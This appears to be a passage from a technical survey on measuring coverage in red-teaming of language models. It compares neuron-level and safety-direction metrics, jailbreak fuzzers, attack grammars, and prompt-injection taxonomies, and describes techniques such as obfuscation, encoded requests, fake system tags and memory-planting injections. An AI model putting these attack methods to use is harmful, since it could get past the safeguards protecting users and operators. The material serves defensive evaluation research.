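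Two attack techniques can therefore be separate rules in a generator without testing separate parts of the model. They may work or fail for the same underlying reason, and a tester cannot tell whether they do by looking at which code ran. The values computed inside the network do differ between prompts, and the proposed substitutes for branch coverage all measure these values.

### Neuron coverage

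The oldest substitute is neuron coverage, introduced in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool for testing image classifiers and other small networks. A neuron, one of the network's internal outputs, counts as covered once a test pushes it above a chosen threshold. Researchers have proposed many variants, but several are impractical for language models because they require running all the training data through the model to find each neuron's normal range. Even without that step, Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 queries.

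They tried five criteria on four open models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of those questions or 500 jailbreak prompts. A useful criterion should rise very little for the paraphrases and a good deal for the jailbreaks. These are the average increases in the attention layers:

| What the criterion measures | 500 paraphrases added | 500 jailbreaks added |
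|---|---|---|
| Neurons above a threshold | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Neurons ever among the ten most active in a layer | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Distinct patterns of most active neurons | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Clusters of similar activations | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| Spread of activations in each layer | 2.8% | 44.0% |

Zhou and colleagues favour the first two criteria. The last criterion varied too much between models, rising by 109% on one and 5% on another when they added jailbreaks. Under the pattern criterion, almost every added prompt counted as new, whether it was a paraphrase or a jailbreak. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 1,500 questions produced 1,500 patterns, and adding 500 prompts of either kind raised the score by about a third.

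The two favoured criteria separate jailbreaks from ordinary questions, but a red team needs to know whether a second jailbreak technique adds anything once it has tried the first, which this comparison does not test. The increase in coverage may also have little to do with safety. Two of the four models had no safety training, and one of them, Pythia-12B, had the largest increase in ordinary neuron coverage (24%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often contain unusual templates and instructions, which would activate unusual neurons in any model.

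Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison in *Antidote or Placebo?*, although on language tasks such as classifying news and judging sentiment rather than jailbreaks. They made small changes to the spelling or wording of inputs that a model handled correctly. Some of the changed copies caused an error and others did not. If neuron coverage detects faults, the error-causing copies should add noticeably more coverage. They added only 0.32% more than the harmless ones, so nearly all of the increase came from the text being new.

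The criteria did better as measures of variety. They tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly the inputs were divided among categories in 30 of 33. Measuring variety is closer to the purpose of a coverage measure, because a new kind of test should count whether or not it exposes a failure. Using neuron coverage to guide test generation raised the number of error-causing inputs by less than 5%.

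Zhou and colleagues report a much larger benefit from guidance in a small trial with jailbreaks. They started with five prompts and had GPT-4 rewrite them over five rounds. One version of the search carried forward the rewrite that added the most neuron coverage, and the other chose at random. In the fifth round, the guided search had 32 successful jailbreaks and the random search had 12. The trial used one model and 250 prompts per method, and it does not show that the guided search found more kinds of attack. Since jailbreaks raise neuron coverage more than ordinary text does, the guided search may have selected the rewrites that looked most like jailbreaks.

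### RACC: coverage of safety-related directions

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neurons have nothing to do with safety and only add noise. Their method first looks for the parts of the hidden state that vary most between harmful requests. They run 100 such requests, the calibration set, through the model and record the hidden states in its middle layers. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, then gives 64 directions. The activation of direction $j$ by a prompt $x$ is

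$$f_j(x) = v_j^{T}\,(h(x) - \mu_0)$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's hidden state, $\mu_0$ the average hidden state of the calibration set and $v_j$ the direction. They also group the calibration prompts into 32 clusters. Six criteria follow, three for single directions and three for combinations:

| Criterion | Share of … that the test prompts cover |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | directions that at least one prompt activates above a threshold |
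| Top-k feature coverage | directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | intensity levels, with ten levels for each direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | clusters that are the nearest one to at least one prompt |
| Pairwise concept coverage | pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together |
| Cluster boundary coverage | clusters with at least one prompt that is nearest to them but still far away |

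Pairwise concept coverage resembles two-way coverage but is less demanding. The 64 directions form 2,016 pairs, and a pair counts as covered once both directions have been high at the same time. Full two-way coverage would also require high with low, low with high and low with low.

Wei and colleagues tested the criteria on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using harmful requests from two public collections, SorryBench and ORBench. They added four kinds of prompt to a basic set and compared the average change in their six criteria with the average change in five neuron-level ones:

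| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The clearest result, in the third row, is that harmless requests, which don't test safety, raised the neuron criteria more than any other addition did but barely changed RACC. This difference affects prompt selection. From a pool in which half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless requests, Wei and colleagues picked half the batches by how much coverage each added. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts picked with RACC were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria and about 50% expected from random selection.

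RACC also rose with the variety of harms. A set of 100 prompts spanning ten categories of harm scored 52% higher on RACC than a set of 100 spanning two, and 1% higher on the neuron criteria.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. In further tests on Vicuna, one of the models, the extra harmful requests from SorryBench raised the three single-direction criteria by 3.2%, 6.7% and 4.4% at the default settings, while successful jailbreaks raised them by 0%, 4.3% and 0.9%. The paper's text, however, describes the opposite pattern.

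Wei and colleagues also require their measure to reward successful attacks, so it doesn't separate rules that were tested from rules that were broken. Branch coverage, by contrast, gives an input that runs a new branch the same credit whether the test passes or fails.

The scores depend heavily on the settings. On Vicuna, the same basic set of prompts had a safety feature coverage of 72%, 52% or 20%, depending on the threshold. On Qwen, the basic set activated virtually every pair of directions, so pairwise coverage could hardly rise. An adaptive version of RACC derives the thresholds from the calibration set, which avoids manual tuning but does not make percentages comparable between models.

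A prompt can also score high without being dangerous. In a case study on Vicuna, the prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions at once, which form 276 pairs.

The calibration set also limits what RACC can measure. When Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm and tested it with prompts from two others, the average score was 25% lower than for prompts from the original two. A type of harm missing from the calibration set may therefore go largely unmeasured. The directions they examined corresponded to subjects, such as deception, harassment, violence and self-harm. RACC can help show which harms a campaign's prompts covered, but the experiments provide little evidence that it distinguishes the techniques those prompts used.

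Finally, RACC needs the model's hidden states. A developer can record these for its own models, and anyone can record them for a model with downloadable weights, but an outside tester who can only send prompts and read replies cannot. Wei and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and left much larger ones as an open question.

Coverage could also be measured over the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Less is Enough* (2026) measures how many relevant features a set of texts activates, in order to generate varied training data. The same measure could describe a set of attacks, but its denominator, the number of relevant features that prompts can activate, is uncertain. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) found that ordinary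 prompts activated over 99% of the features in several autoencoders for a model's first layer, but a smaller share in deeper layers. Some of the inactive features may be rare, and others may never activate, like server replies that a protocol grammar allows but a particular server never gives.

### Feedback from success alone

Early prompt fuzzers had no substitute for branch coverage and used the judge's verdict as feedback. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool modelled on AFL. It starts with a pool of 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a blank for a harmful question. In each round, the tool picks a template, has a language model rewrite it, fills in a question and sends the result to the target. It adds the new template to the pool if the judge finds that the attack succeeded, and discards it otherwise.

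This last step differs from AFL's, which keeps an input that reached new code even if nothing went wrong. GPTFuzzer keeps a template only if it succeeds. Yu and colleagues sort responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and count only the last two as successes. GPTFuzzer therefore discards a new kind of template that moves a target from full to partial refusal, although it might have been a good starting point.

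Templates that succeed are also the ones that produce descendants, which narrows the search. One of the selection strategies that Yu and colleagues tried picks the template with the highest value of

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n+1}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward so far, $n$ the number of times the tool has picked it, $N$ the total number of rounds and $c$ a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked, and the second favours neglected ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an early success can still lead the tool to concentrate on one template and its descendants. Their preferred strategy arranges the templates in a family tree, reduces the reward as a line of descent gets longer and sometimes returns to an earlier ancestor.

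That spreads the search over more families, but not necessarily over more techniques, because two of the original templates may use the same technique and the tool cannot detect this. Its attack success rate of more than 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2 measures the share of questions answered, not how many different techniques worked. Other tools can also search narrowly. Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI's GPT-Red collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

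Success-only feedback also adds failed templates to the pool when the judge mistakes them for successes. GPTFuzzer's judge is a small language model that correctly identified 94% of successful attacks in a validation set and wrongly accepted 2.7% of unsuccessful ones. Against a robust target, these false acceptances can outnumber the real successes. If 1% of attempts succeed and the error rates stay the same, 10,000 attempts would add about 94 working templates to the pool and about 270 that do not work.

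*NeuronFuzz* (2026) replaces the verdict with a continuous "safety alarm" score, which it reads from the target's neurons and uses to rank candidate prompts, often without waiting for a response. The score can give credit for partial progress, but it measures how strongly a prompt sets off the alarm, not whether the campaign has tried that kind of prompt before. Like RACC, NeuronFuzz needs access to the model's internals.

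A fuzzer could use the generator rules to judge whether a prompt is new. It would keep a prompt if it was the first valid trial of a technique or combination of techniques, regardless of how the target replied. This works even when testers can only send prompts and read replies, but it requires a list of techniques and a reliable way to tell which of them a prompt uses.

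## Drawing up the rules for attacks on a language model

A red team has to draw up its own rules, whereas a software tester can often take them from an existing grammar. The red team's rules may be steps for transforming a text, cells in a grid, kinds of technique, or answers to questions about the whole situation. The choice determines what a coverage score counts and greatly affects how high it is.

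### Composing text transformations

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, describe the closest thing to a grammar for jailbreaks. Their language, h4rm3l, represents an attack as a short program that takes a plain harmful request and returns a transformed one. The program chains together steps from a library, such as translating the request, encoding it or rephrasing it persuasively. The attack is separate from the request, so a tester can apply the same program $p$ to many requests and calculate its attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which it works:

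$$\mathrm{ASR}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{I}}\, H(x, LM(p(x)))$$

Here $x$ is a request from a collection $\mathcal{I}$, $LM(p(x))$ is the target's response to the transformed request, and $H$ is 1 if the judge finds the response harmful and 0 if not.

A search tool uses a language model to write new programs. In each round, the model reads 15 examples and proposes 20 more. The tool tries each valid proposal on five requests and adds it to the pool of examples if its success rate is above the pool's average. The tool generated 15,891 attacks, 2,656 of which had an estimated success rate of at least 40%.

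If each library step is a rule, the program records exactly which rules an attack used and in what order. Testers could then count chains of steps much as they count k-paths. Chains are worth testing because attacks with more steps generally had higher success rates.

Two of the steps cause difficulty because they are general-purpose. One adds any text before or after the request, and the other runs any Python function on it. The second can express every transformation of a text, so testers could claim 100% coverage of a two-rule list without having tried any specific kind of attack. The same attack can also be described using either a specific step or a general one, and the two descriptions would count towards different rules.

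Specific steps also made the search more effective. With the full library, the 20 best attacks on GPT-4o reached an average success rate of over 80% within ten rounds. With only the two general steps, the average was still below 70% after 80 rounds. A red team that counts rules in such a language should leave the general steps off the list or record what each use of them did.

### Grids of harms, aims and techniques

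Other rule sets cross two lists. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, combine ten categories of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and the tool tries to improve it:

1. Pick a prompt from the grid at random and a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
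2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt twice, first for the new category of harm and then for the new style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the response with the response to the destination cell's current prompt.
5. Keep whichever prompt produced the more harmful response.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against a Llama 2 and a Llama 3 model, and 98% worked against two less robust models.

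A full grid may contain far fewer than 100 different attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, so near-identical prompts can fill many cells. When they removed step 3 to test the effect, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, and a score for how much wording the prompts share rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The tool was reusing its best prompts across the grid, which a count of filled cells would not show. The grid also keeps only the best prompt in each cell, so it does not show whether a cell has received one trial or fifty.

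Later users have changed the grid. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a version with ten risks and twelve styles, which makes 120 cells. If the larger grid adds two styles to the original ten, a campaign that filled all 100 original cells would cover 83% of it.

The grid in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, which showed how narrow three popular benchmarks are, has a different purpose. Its four rows are the attacker's aims: harmful output, control of the system and its tools, theft of information, and disruption of the service. Its six columns are the defences that an attack can get around:

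- the priority of some instructions over others
- the model's alignment training, which persuasion can undermine
- filters on the input, which obfuscation can evade
- safety measures that work only on text
- the boundary between trusted instructions and outside data
- protections for the model's internals

A written rule separates the first two rows. An attack belongs in the first row if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and in the second if it succeeds when the model takes an action, such as calling a tool.

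To fill this grid, the researchers had a language model extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 published papers, merged these into 2,521 groups, and sorted the groups into a taxonomy of 507 attack types. Each type belongs to one cell of the grid.

### Technique alone, or technique in context

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify prompt injections only by how the attacker constructs the text. They set aside what the text asks for, how it reaches the model and how the attacker found it. The result is PIAtlas, the taxonomy behind *AutoPI*. It starts from a simplified account in which a model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction, each based on a different part of the text. An attacker can change any of these parts while asking for the same thing, which gives six classes. The counts below are for the version used in *AutoPI*:

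| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | the apparent source | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | how legible the text is | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | the situation or the model's role | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | the form of the response | 3 | 18 |
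| Total | | 34 | 132 |

The labels apply to stretches of text, so a single prompt can have several. In the public benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the median attack template combined three techniques from two classes. Short rules cover the cases that people are likely to confuse. For example, a claim of authority made through a fake system tag is structural spoofing, but the same claim in ordinary prose is social engineering. Arguing that the model should not refuse is social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion.

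Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, argue that the injected text is not enough. Suppose a document contains a sentence asking the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, an agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection. If the user had told the agent to do whatever the document said, sending the report would be the right response. They therefore classify the instruction together with the user's task and the system, using nine two-way questions:

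- Does the system trust the source of the instruction?
- Does the attack need several separate inputs?
- Can the user see the instruction?
- Could a person understand it without decoding or translating it?
- Does it apply only under a stated condition?
- Does it try to change the agent itself, for example its memory?
- Is it on the same topic as the user's request?
- Does it try to change which actions the agent takes, or only the content?
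- Does it disrupt the user's original task?

A question is included only if it draws a distinction that no other question fully captures and its answer affects which defences can work. The question about changing the agent meets both conditions. A defence that limits the influence of untrusted sources can stop many ordinary injections, but it may not stop one that plants a rule in the agent's memory, because the agent can treat that rule as trusted guidance in a later session.

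Some answers also depend on the observer. Whether an instruction is visible depends on the user's view of the page, and whether it is understandable depends on the reader's languages and technical background. A tester has to specify the view and the reader before counting anything.

The nine questions barely cover technique, so an attack that impersonates the user's boss could have the same nine answers as one that invents a fictional world. PIAtlas distinguishes those two attacks but does not record whether the system trusted their source. A red team that tests an agent would need both lists and should keep them separate.

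### What makes a rule set countable

In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis require a taxonomy that measures coverage to have classes that do not overlap, follow a single axis, and use units concrete enough for a language model to write an attack from each one. To calculate a meaningful percentage, testers also need to know which combinations are impossible and which version of the list they are using.

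A prompt that combines a persona with an encoded request has two separate features, so it should count towards two rules. But if two rules overlap, so that a single feature fits both, a campaign can get credit twice for the same thing. This is why PIAtlas needs its rules for borderline cases.

Each list of rules should have a single axis, because a list that mixes several can overstate coverage. If one list includes "role play", "fraud" and "email", a single role-play prompt about fraud, sent by email, covers three items although it tests only one technique. With separate lists of techniques, harms and channels, the same prompt covers one item on each, and testers can deliberately count combinations of the three.

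Search methods are easy to confuse with techniques. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), for example, uses a model's gradients to search for strings of characters that get past the model's safety training. These strings are a kind of obfuscation, which an attacker could also have found another way, so both PIAtlas and the grid in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* classify such an attack by the text it produces.

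Counting impossible combinations can make the score much too low. The nine questions from Chang and colleagues have $2^9 = 512$ combinations of answers. An assistant with no tools and no stored state gives an attacker no actions to redirect and no memory to change, which fixes two of the answers and leaves at most $2^7 = 128$ combinations. A campaign that tried all 128 should score 100%, but it would score 25% if the testers still divided by 512.

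Impossible cells are sometimes hard to identify. Five of the 24 cells in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* contain no attack type. The researchers regard three of these as gaps in the literature and the other two as cells where an attack would have to defeat two defences at once. They keep all five in the denominator. But one of the three gaps is the theft of information through indirect injection, which their own audit lists as tested by both InjecAgent and AgentDojo. An empty cell may therefore result from how the researchers sorted the attacks rather than from a limit on what attackers can do.

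The number of sub-techniques rose from 131 in the PIAtlas paper of October 2026 to 132 in the *AutoPI* paper of November 2026. The change is small, but it took about a month, and a coverage percentage reported without a version soon becomes impossible to check.

### How the size of the units changes the score

The fewer and broader the rules, the easier it is to cover them all. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses six categories of failure, including data exfiltration, misuse of tools and reward hacking, which means satisfying a metric without doing the task. For a set of prompts $A$ and $k$ categories, its coverage score is

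$$C(A) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}\left(\max_{p \in A} V_j(p, M(p)) > \tau_j\right)$$

$V_j$ is a detector's score for category $j$, given a prompt $p$ and the target's response $M(p)$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the highest score in the category exceeds the threshold $\tau_j$, so a single finding fills a category. The paper compares five ways of attacking the open model GPT-OSS-20B with the same number of queries:

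| Method | Confirmed failures | Categories filled |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Published templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an automated tool | 23 | 6 of 6 |
| The paper's own system | 47 | 6 of 6 |

The last three methods all have a perfect score, although one found more than twice as many failures as another. Six findings would have been enough for that score. The score does reflect extreme concentration. When the researchers removed the coverage requirement from their system, it still found 44 failures, but in only two categories. However, like the measure that Damianakis and Psounis use, the score counts the categories in which a method found failures, not all the categories it tested.

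PIAtlas shows how granularity affects measured coverage within one rule set. A campaign that tests one sub-technique from each of the six classes would cover 100% of the classes, 18% of the techniques and less than 5% of the sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis broke Qwen3.6-35B with attacks from all six classes, but with just over 90% of the techniques.

Finer units take more trials to test. At ten valid trials per rule, the six classes need 60 trials and the 132 sub-techniques need 1,320. People also disagree more often about which finer unit an attack belongs to.

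The benchmark audit in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* can produce almost any figure, depending on the unit. HarmBench covers four cells, all in the row for harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells as each other, in the rows for control of the system and theft of information. From the paper's tables, the combined coverage of the three benchmarks is:

| Unit | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
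| Attacker's aims (rows) | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Defences bypassed (columns) | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells, leaving out those with only a few methods | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Attack types that belong to a covered cell | 409 of 507 | 81% |

The researchers prefer to count cells, because the number of attack types in a cell depends on how much attention it has received. They think service disruption has few types because few people have studied it, and that it may still do serious damage. This is a good reason not to rely on the 81%. But counting cells gives the cell with 125 attack types the same weight as a cell with one.

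They also argue that their finding does not depend on the resolution of the grid. This holds for the gaps, because none of these benchmarks, and none of three others they checked, tests service disruption or attacks on the model's internals, however the cells are drawn. But anyone could raise or lower the percentage by merging or splitting cells, so the named gaps are the more useful result.

### Attacks that no list contains

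The main objection to rule coverage for language models is that it has no fixed denominator, because nothing defines the full set of attacks the way a grammar defines the full set of k-paths. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about $10^{250}$ possible texts of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and nobody knows how many distinct techniques they contain.

Published attacks are hard to count. The 932 papers in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* use 29 names for GCG, so a list compiled from names alone could have 29 rules where it needs one. Merging these variants and other duplicates reduced the 6,366 mentions to 2,521 groups.

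New attacks keep appearing, and there is no sign in these data that the list is nearly complete. In about 18% of the mentions, the paper was introducing the attack as its own. This share fell from 27% in the second half of 2023 to 15% in the second half of 2024, but had risen to 20% by the first half of 2026. The researchers conclude that roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy.

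The figure is a share of mentions, so it falls when papers cite many famous old attacks, and it does not quite measure how fast a rule set would grow. Of the 2,521 groups, 1,133 (45%) count as some paper's new contribution, which the researchers consider an upper bound. But a new attack does not always need a new rule. The researchers placed 94% of the groups among their 507 types and rejected the rest as out of scope or not really attacks.

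New attacks fit so easily partly because many types are broad. Sixty are catch-alls that each hold at least ten distinct techniques. The largest, for images with small adversarial changes, holds 126. A red team that tried one such image could mark the whole type as covered.

PIAtlas has the same property at a higher level. Damianakis and Psounis compared it with the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes and found that none required a seventh class. They describe the claim that the six classes are complete as a hypothesis that evidence could refute. That would be difficult in practice, because any injection that fits none of the other definitions counts as instruction manipulation by default.

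Their conditions for adding a class are also strict. The new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, and it must not be expressible as a technique within one. It must also have appeared in at least three independent public sources and require a distinct kind of defence. These conditions keep the taxonomy from growing needlessly, but a new mechanism would not get its own class until several sources had reported it.

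It is hard to make a rule set both stable and detailed. New attacks fit into broad classes without changing them, but a detailed list needs constant additions to cover them.

### Coverage of a dated list

Coverage is always relative to a particular list on a particular date. A team might report that it tested 31 of the 34 techniques in the October 2026 version of PIAtlas, without claiming anything about other attacks. This is precise enough for another team to check, or to compare with its own campaign against the same list. It also identifies the three techniques that nobody tried.

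Code coverage is also relative, because it describes the tests for one version of a program, but that version contains every part of the program that could fail under test. A list of attacks, by contrast, may omit a technique that already works against the target. Stating the date makes the coverage claim accurate, but it does not make the campaign more thorough.

The missing techniques are also unlikely to resemble the listed ones. Developers train their models against known attacks, so a target will probably be strongest against the attacks on an established list. Damianakis and Psounis similarly argue that, as models improve, fixed benchmarks increasingly measure how stale their own attacks are. In their study of public attack data, they also compared benchmarks with submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack a defended email assistant. The competitors favoured mechanisms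 that the benchmarks tested relatively little.

The earlier argument about the weakest class applies even to full coverage if the list is incomplete, because a target that resists all 34 techniques may still be vulnerable to one that isn't listed.

A dated list is good enough for comparing campaigns and planning the next one. It cannot support a claim such as "we have tested 90% of possible attacks", because nobody knows the total. Teams can keep their prompts and score them again when the list changes. If a campaign has tested 31 of 34 techniques and the list grows to 40, its coverage drops from 91% to 78% unless some of the old prompts use the new techniques. Teams can also count attacks that fit no rule separately, because putting them all in the nearest category would hide gaps in the list.

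### Rules learned from examples

A red team might hope to avoid these choices by having a program learn the rules from a large collection of attacks. Software testers use a similar method, grammar mining, to infer a program's input grammar automatically. Most grammar miners start from sample inputs. Some can only run the program to see whether it accepts an input, and others also analyse its code.

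Researchers usually evaluate a mined grammar by comparing it with a human-written reference grammar. Precision is the share of inputs generated from the mined grammar that the reference grammar accepts, and recall is the share of inputs generated from the reference grammar that the mined grammar accepts. To measure both, researchers typically generate 1,000 random inputs from each grammar and limit how deeply the symbols can nest.

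*Input Grammars in Practice* (Bettscheider, 2025) shows how badly the standard procedure for scoring a mined grammar can fail. Bettscheider constructed a grammar that accepts any text and scored it as the mined grammar against a reference grammar for the data format JSON. Its precision should have been very low, since most random text is not valid JSON. But the rule for arbitrary text was more than ten levels down, and the procedure never reached it. The procedure generated only digits, which are valid JSON, so the grammar scored 100% on both measures.

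His alternative generates an input for each k-path in a grammar, so it covers every rule, however deep. When he re-evaluated the grammars from five recent mining tools this way, precision dropped significantly for 22% of the grammars and recall for 30%. One of the tools, Arvada, had inferred a grammar for Tiny-C, a very small programming language. That grammar's precision was 75% for single symbols but only 46% for chains of five, because it included many of the right symbols but often combined them incorrectly.

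Miners that rely on samples also tend to miss any feature the samples don't contain. Bettscheider's own tool, Stalagmite, avoids this by analysing the code that reads the input instead of samples. This cannot be done for attacks on a language model, because the model has no such code that determines which attacks are possible. A list of attack rules learned from samples would therefore depend entirely on which attacks had been collected.

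There is also no reference grammar for attacks, so nobody can calculate the recall of a learned list. At best, researchers can check how many of the attacks in their sources they have extracted. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, an expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks. The language model had extracted 76 of them, and the nine it missed were all lesser-known. The researchers also added 106 attack types that no paper in the collection mentioned, based on other security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats. These make up more than a fifth of the taxonomy, and a program that learned only from the papers would probably have left them out.

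## Deciding which rule a prompt has exercised

Testers can measure coverage of a list of attack rules only if they know which rules each prompt used. When a grammar generates the prompt, identifying the rules takes no judgement, because the derivation tree records every production. The attack programs of Doumbouya and colleagues similarly list the steps that transformed each request. But some steps have a language model translate or rephrase the text, and the program records only that the step ran, not whether the model followed its instructions. When a language model writes the whole prompt, the instruction it received may be the only record.

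### Requested and realised rules

The requested rule is the one the tester told the generator to use, and the realised rules are those the finished prompt uses. A tester might ask for a fictional setting and get a prompt that states the request plainly, or one that adds a claim of authority to the fiction.

Damianakis and Psounis measured how often the technique requested from a generator differs from the one found in its output. Their tool, AutoPI, has a language model write an injection for one sub-technique at a time, and a separate procedure later labels the finished text. They compared the labels with the requests for 132 successful injections. The labellers found the requested sub-technique in 73% of them, the technique it belongs to in 78%, and the class in 85%. Crediting each success to the requested technique would have credited 29 of the 132 to techniques that the labellers did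 not find in the text. Some of these mismatches may be the labellers' mistakes. The comparison also leaves out failed injections, which a tester needs to include when counting tested rules.

On a second benchmark, AutoPI's generator declined some of the attack goals and returned no usable text for 24% of attempts. Scenarios in which no attack succeeded therefore received an average of 378 runs instead of the planned 529.

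Existing tools differ in which rule they record. Samvelyan and colleagues file each prompt under the requested cell of their grid, partly because a classifier "can be inaccurate". One of their two success measures partially checks the harm category, since it counts a prompt only if the response violates the cell's category, but they have no equivalent check for attack style. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train attacker models on a similar grid but have a language model judge the style of each finished prompt. Their list includes "straightforward request", which the judge can use for prompts that show no particular technique. But the judge must pick a single style, so a role-play prompt full of slang is counted under only one of the two.

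Coverage should count realised rules, though requested rules are useful for planning a campaign and checking the generator. If a tester requests a rule 20 times and only six prompts realise it, the rule has had at most six valid trials, and the generator's instructions probably need work. A prompt that realises a different rule can count towards that rule instead, as long as it carries the harmful request. The log should therefore record both the requested and the realised rule for each prompt.

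Broken rules are harder to count when a prompt uses several rules at once. AutoPI's injections contained 2.1 sub-techniques on average, while those from the three tools it was compared with contained five or six. If a prompt with five techniques succeeds, each technique gets credit, although one alone may have caused the success. A tester can find out which by removing the techniques one at a time and rerunning the prompt.

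### Labelling the attack instead of the outcome

Some categories describe the effect an attacker wants. Chang and colleagues, for example, ask whether an injection disrupts the user's original task. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor, and an injected instruction tells it to send the report to both the supervisor and the attacker. The attack is designed to let the user's task succeed, but a weak model might send the report only to the attacker. A tester who labelled the attack by that outcome would record it as disrupting the task.

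Chang and colleagues label each attack's intended effect and separately record what the agent did. Otherwise the same attack could change category from one target or run to the next. A benchmark full of attacks meant to preserve the user's task might appear to have none because the target was too weak to finish the task.

This is consistent with counting realised rules. The labeller still works from the finished prompt, because the intended effect is the one requested in the prompt, whatever instruction the generator received. For these categories, the labeller also needs to know the user's task and the tools available to the agent.

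Wang and colleagues use a classifier that reads both the prompt and the target's response to decide the category of harm, so the outcome can affect the label. The same prompt can therefore be assigned to different cells for different targets, and a refusal contains little harm for the classifier to categorise.

### Prompts that lose the request

A prompt can use the right technique but lose the harmful request, which makes the trial invalid. Even a refusal then provides no evidence about how the target would handle that request.

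The usual judge cannot detect when a transformed prompt has lost the original request, because it compares the response only with that request. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the judge is not given the transformed prompt, because its wording may have changed too much for the comparison. Using the original request prevents a harmless answer to a softened prompt from counting as a successful attack. But the judge returns the same verdict, "no failure", whether the target resisted the request or never received it.

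Doumbouya and colleagues separate refusals from "unclear" responses, which include irrelevant answers. Both count as unsuccessful attacks, but a tester can start by checking the prompts that drew unclear responses. Their classifier separates the two imperfectly, matching the human consensus on only 78% of 122 responses. A refusal also doesn't prove that the request stayed intact, since a target may refuse a garbled prompt for looking suspicious.

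The request can also be intact but unreadable to the target. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, rewrote prompts in a simple letter-substitution code. The code is reversible, so for any text $x$ and transformation $T$,

$$T^{-1}(T(x)) = x$$

and the prompt loses no information. GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful responses to the encoded harmful requests, which might look like perfect safety. However, it also scored 0% on three sets of ordinary questions in the same code, although it had scored between 79% and 91% on them in plain text.

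After the model was fine-tuned to use the code, it scored between 53% and 90% on the encoded questions and gave harmful responses to 74.3% of the encoded harmful requests. Some training examples were harmful, which may explain part of the increase. But Gemini 3 Flash learned the code only from examples in its prompt, and its rate of harmful responses also rose, from 2.3% in plain text to 43.0% in code.

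Asking the target ordinary questions in the same form as the attack is a good way to check whether it can read that form. Testers should use several kinds of question. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68.3% of one set of encoded reasoning questions correctly but only 4.7% of the encoded maths problems. It gave harmful responses to 67% of the encoded harmful requests, so a tester who checked only maths would have thrown out trials that exposed real failures.

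A prompt that the target cannot read is still a valid trial because it contains the request, and the result shows that the attack currently fails. But it provides no evidence that the target would refuse a request it understood, and the next version of the model may be able to read the code. It is best to report rules that produce unreadable prompts separately from those that the target understood and resisted.

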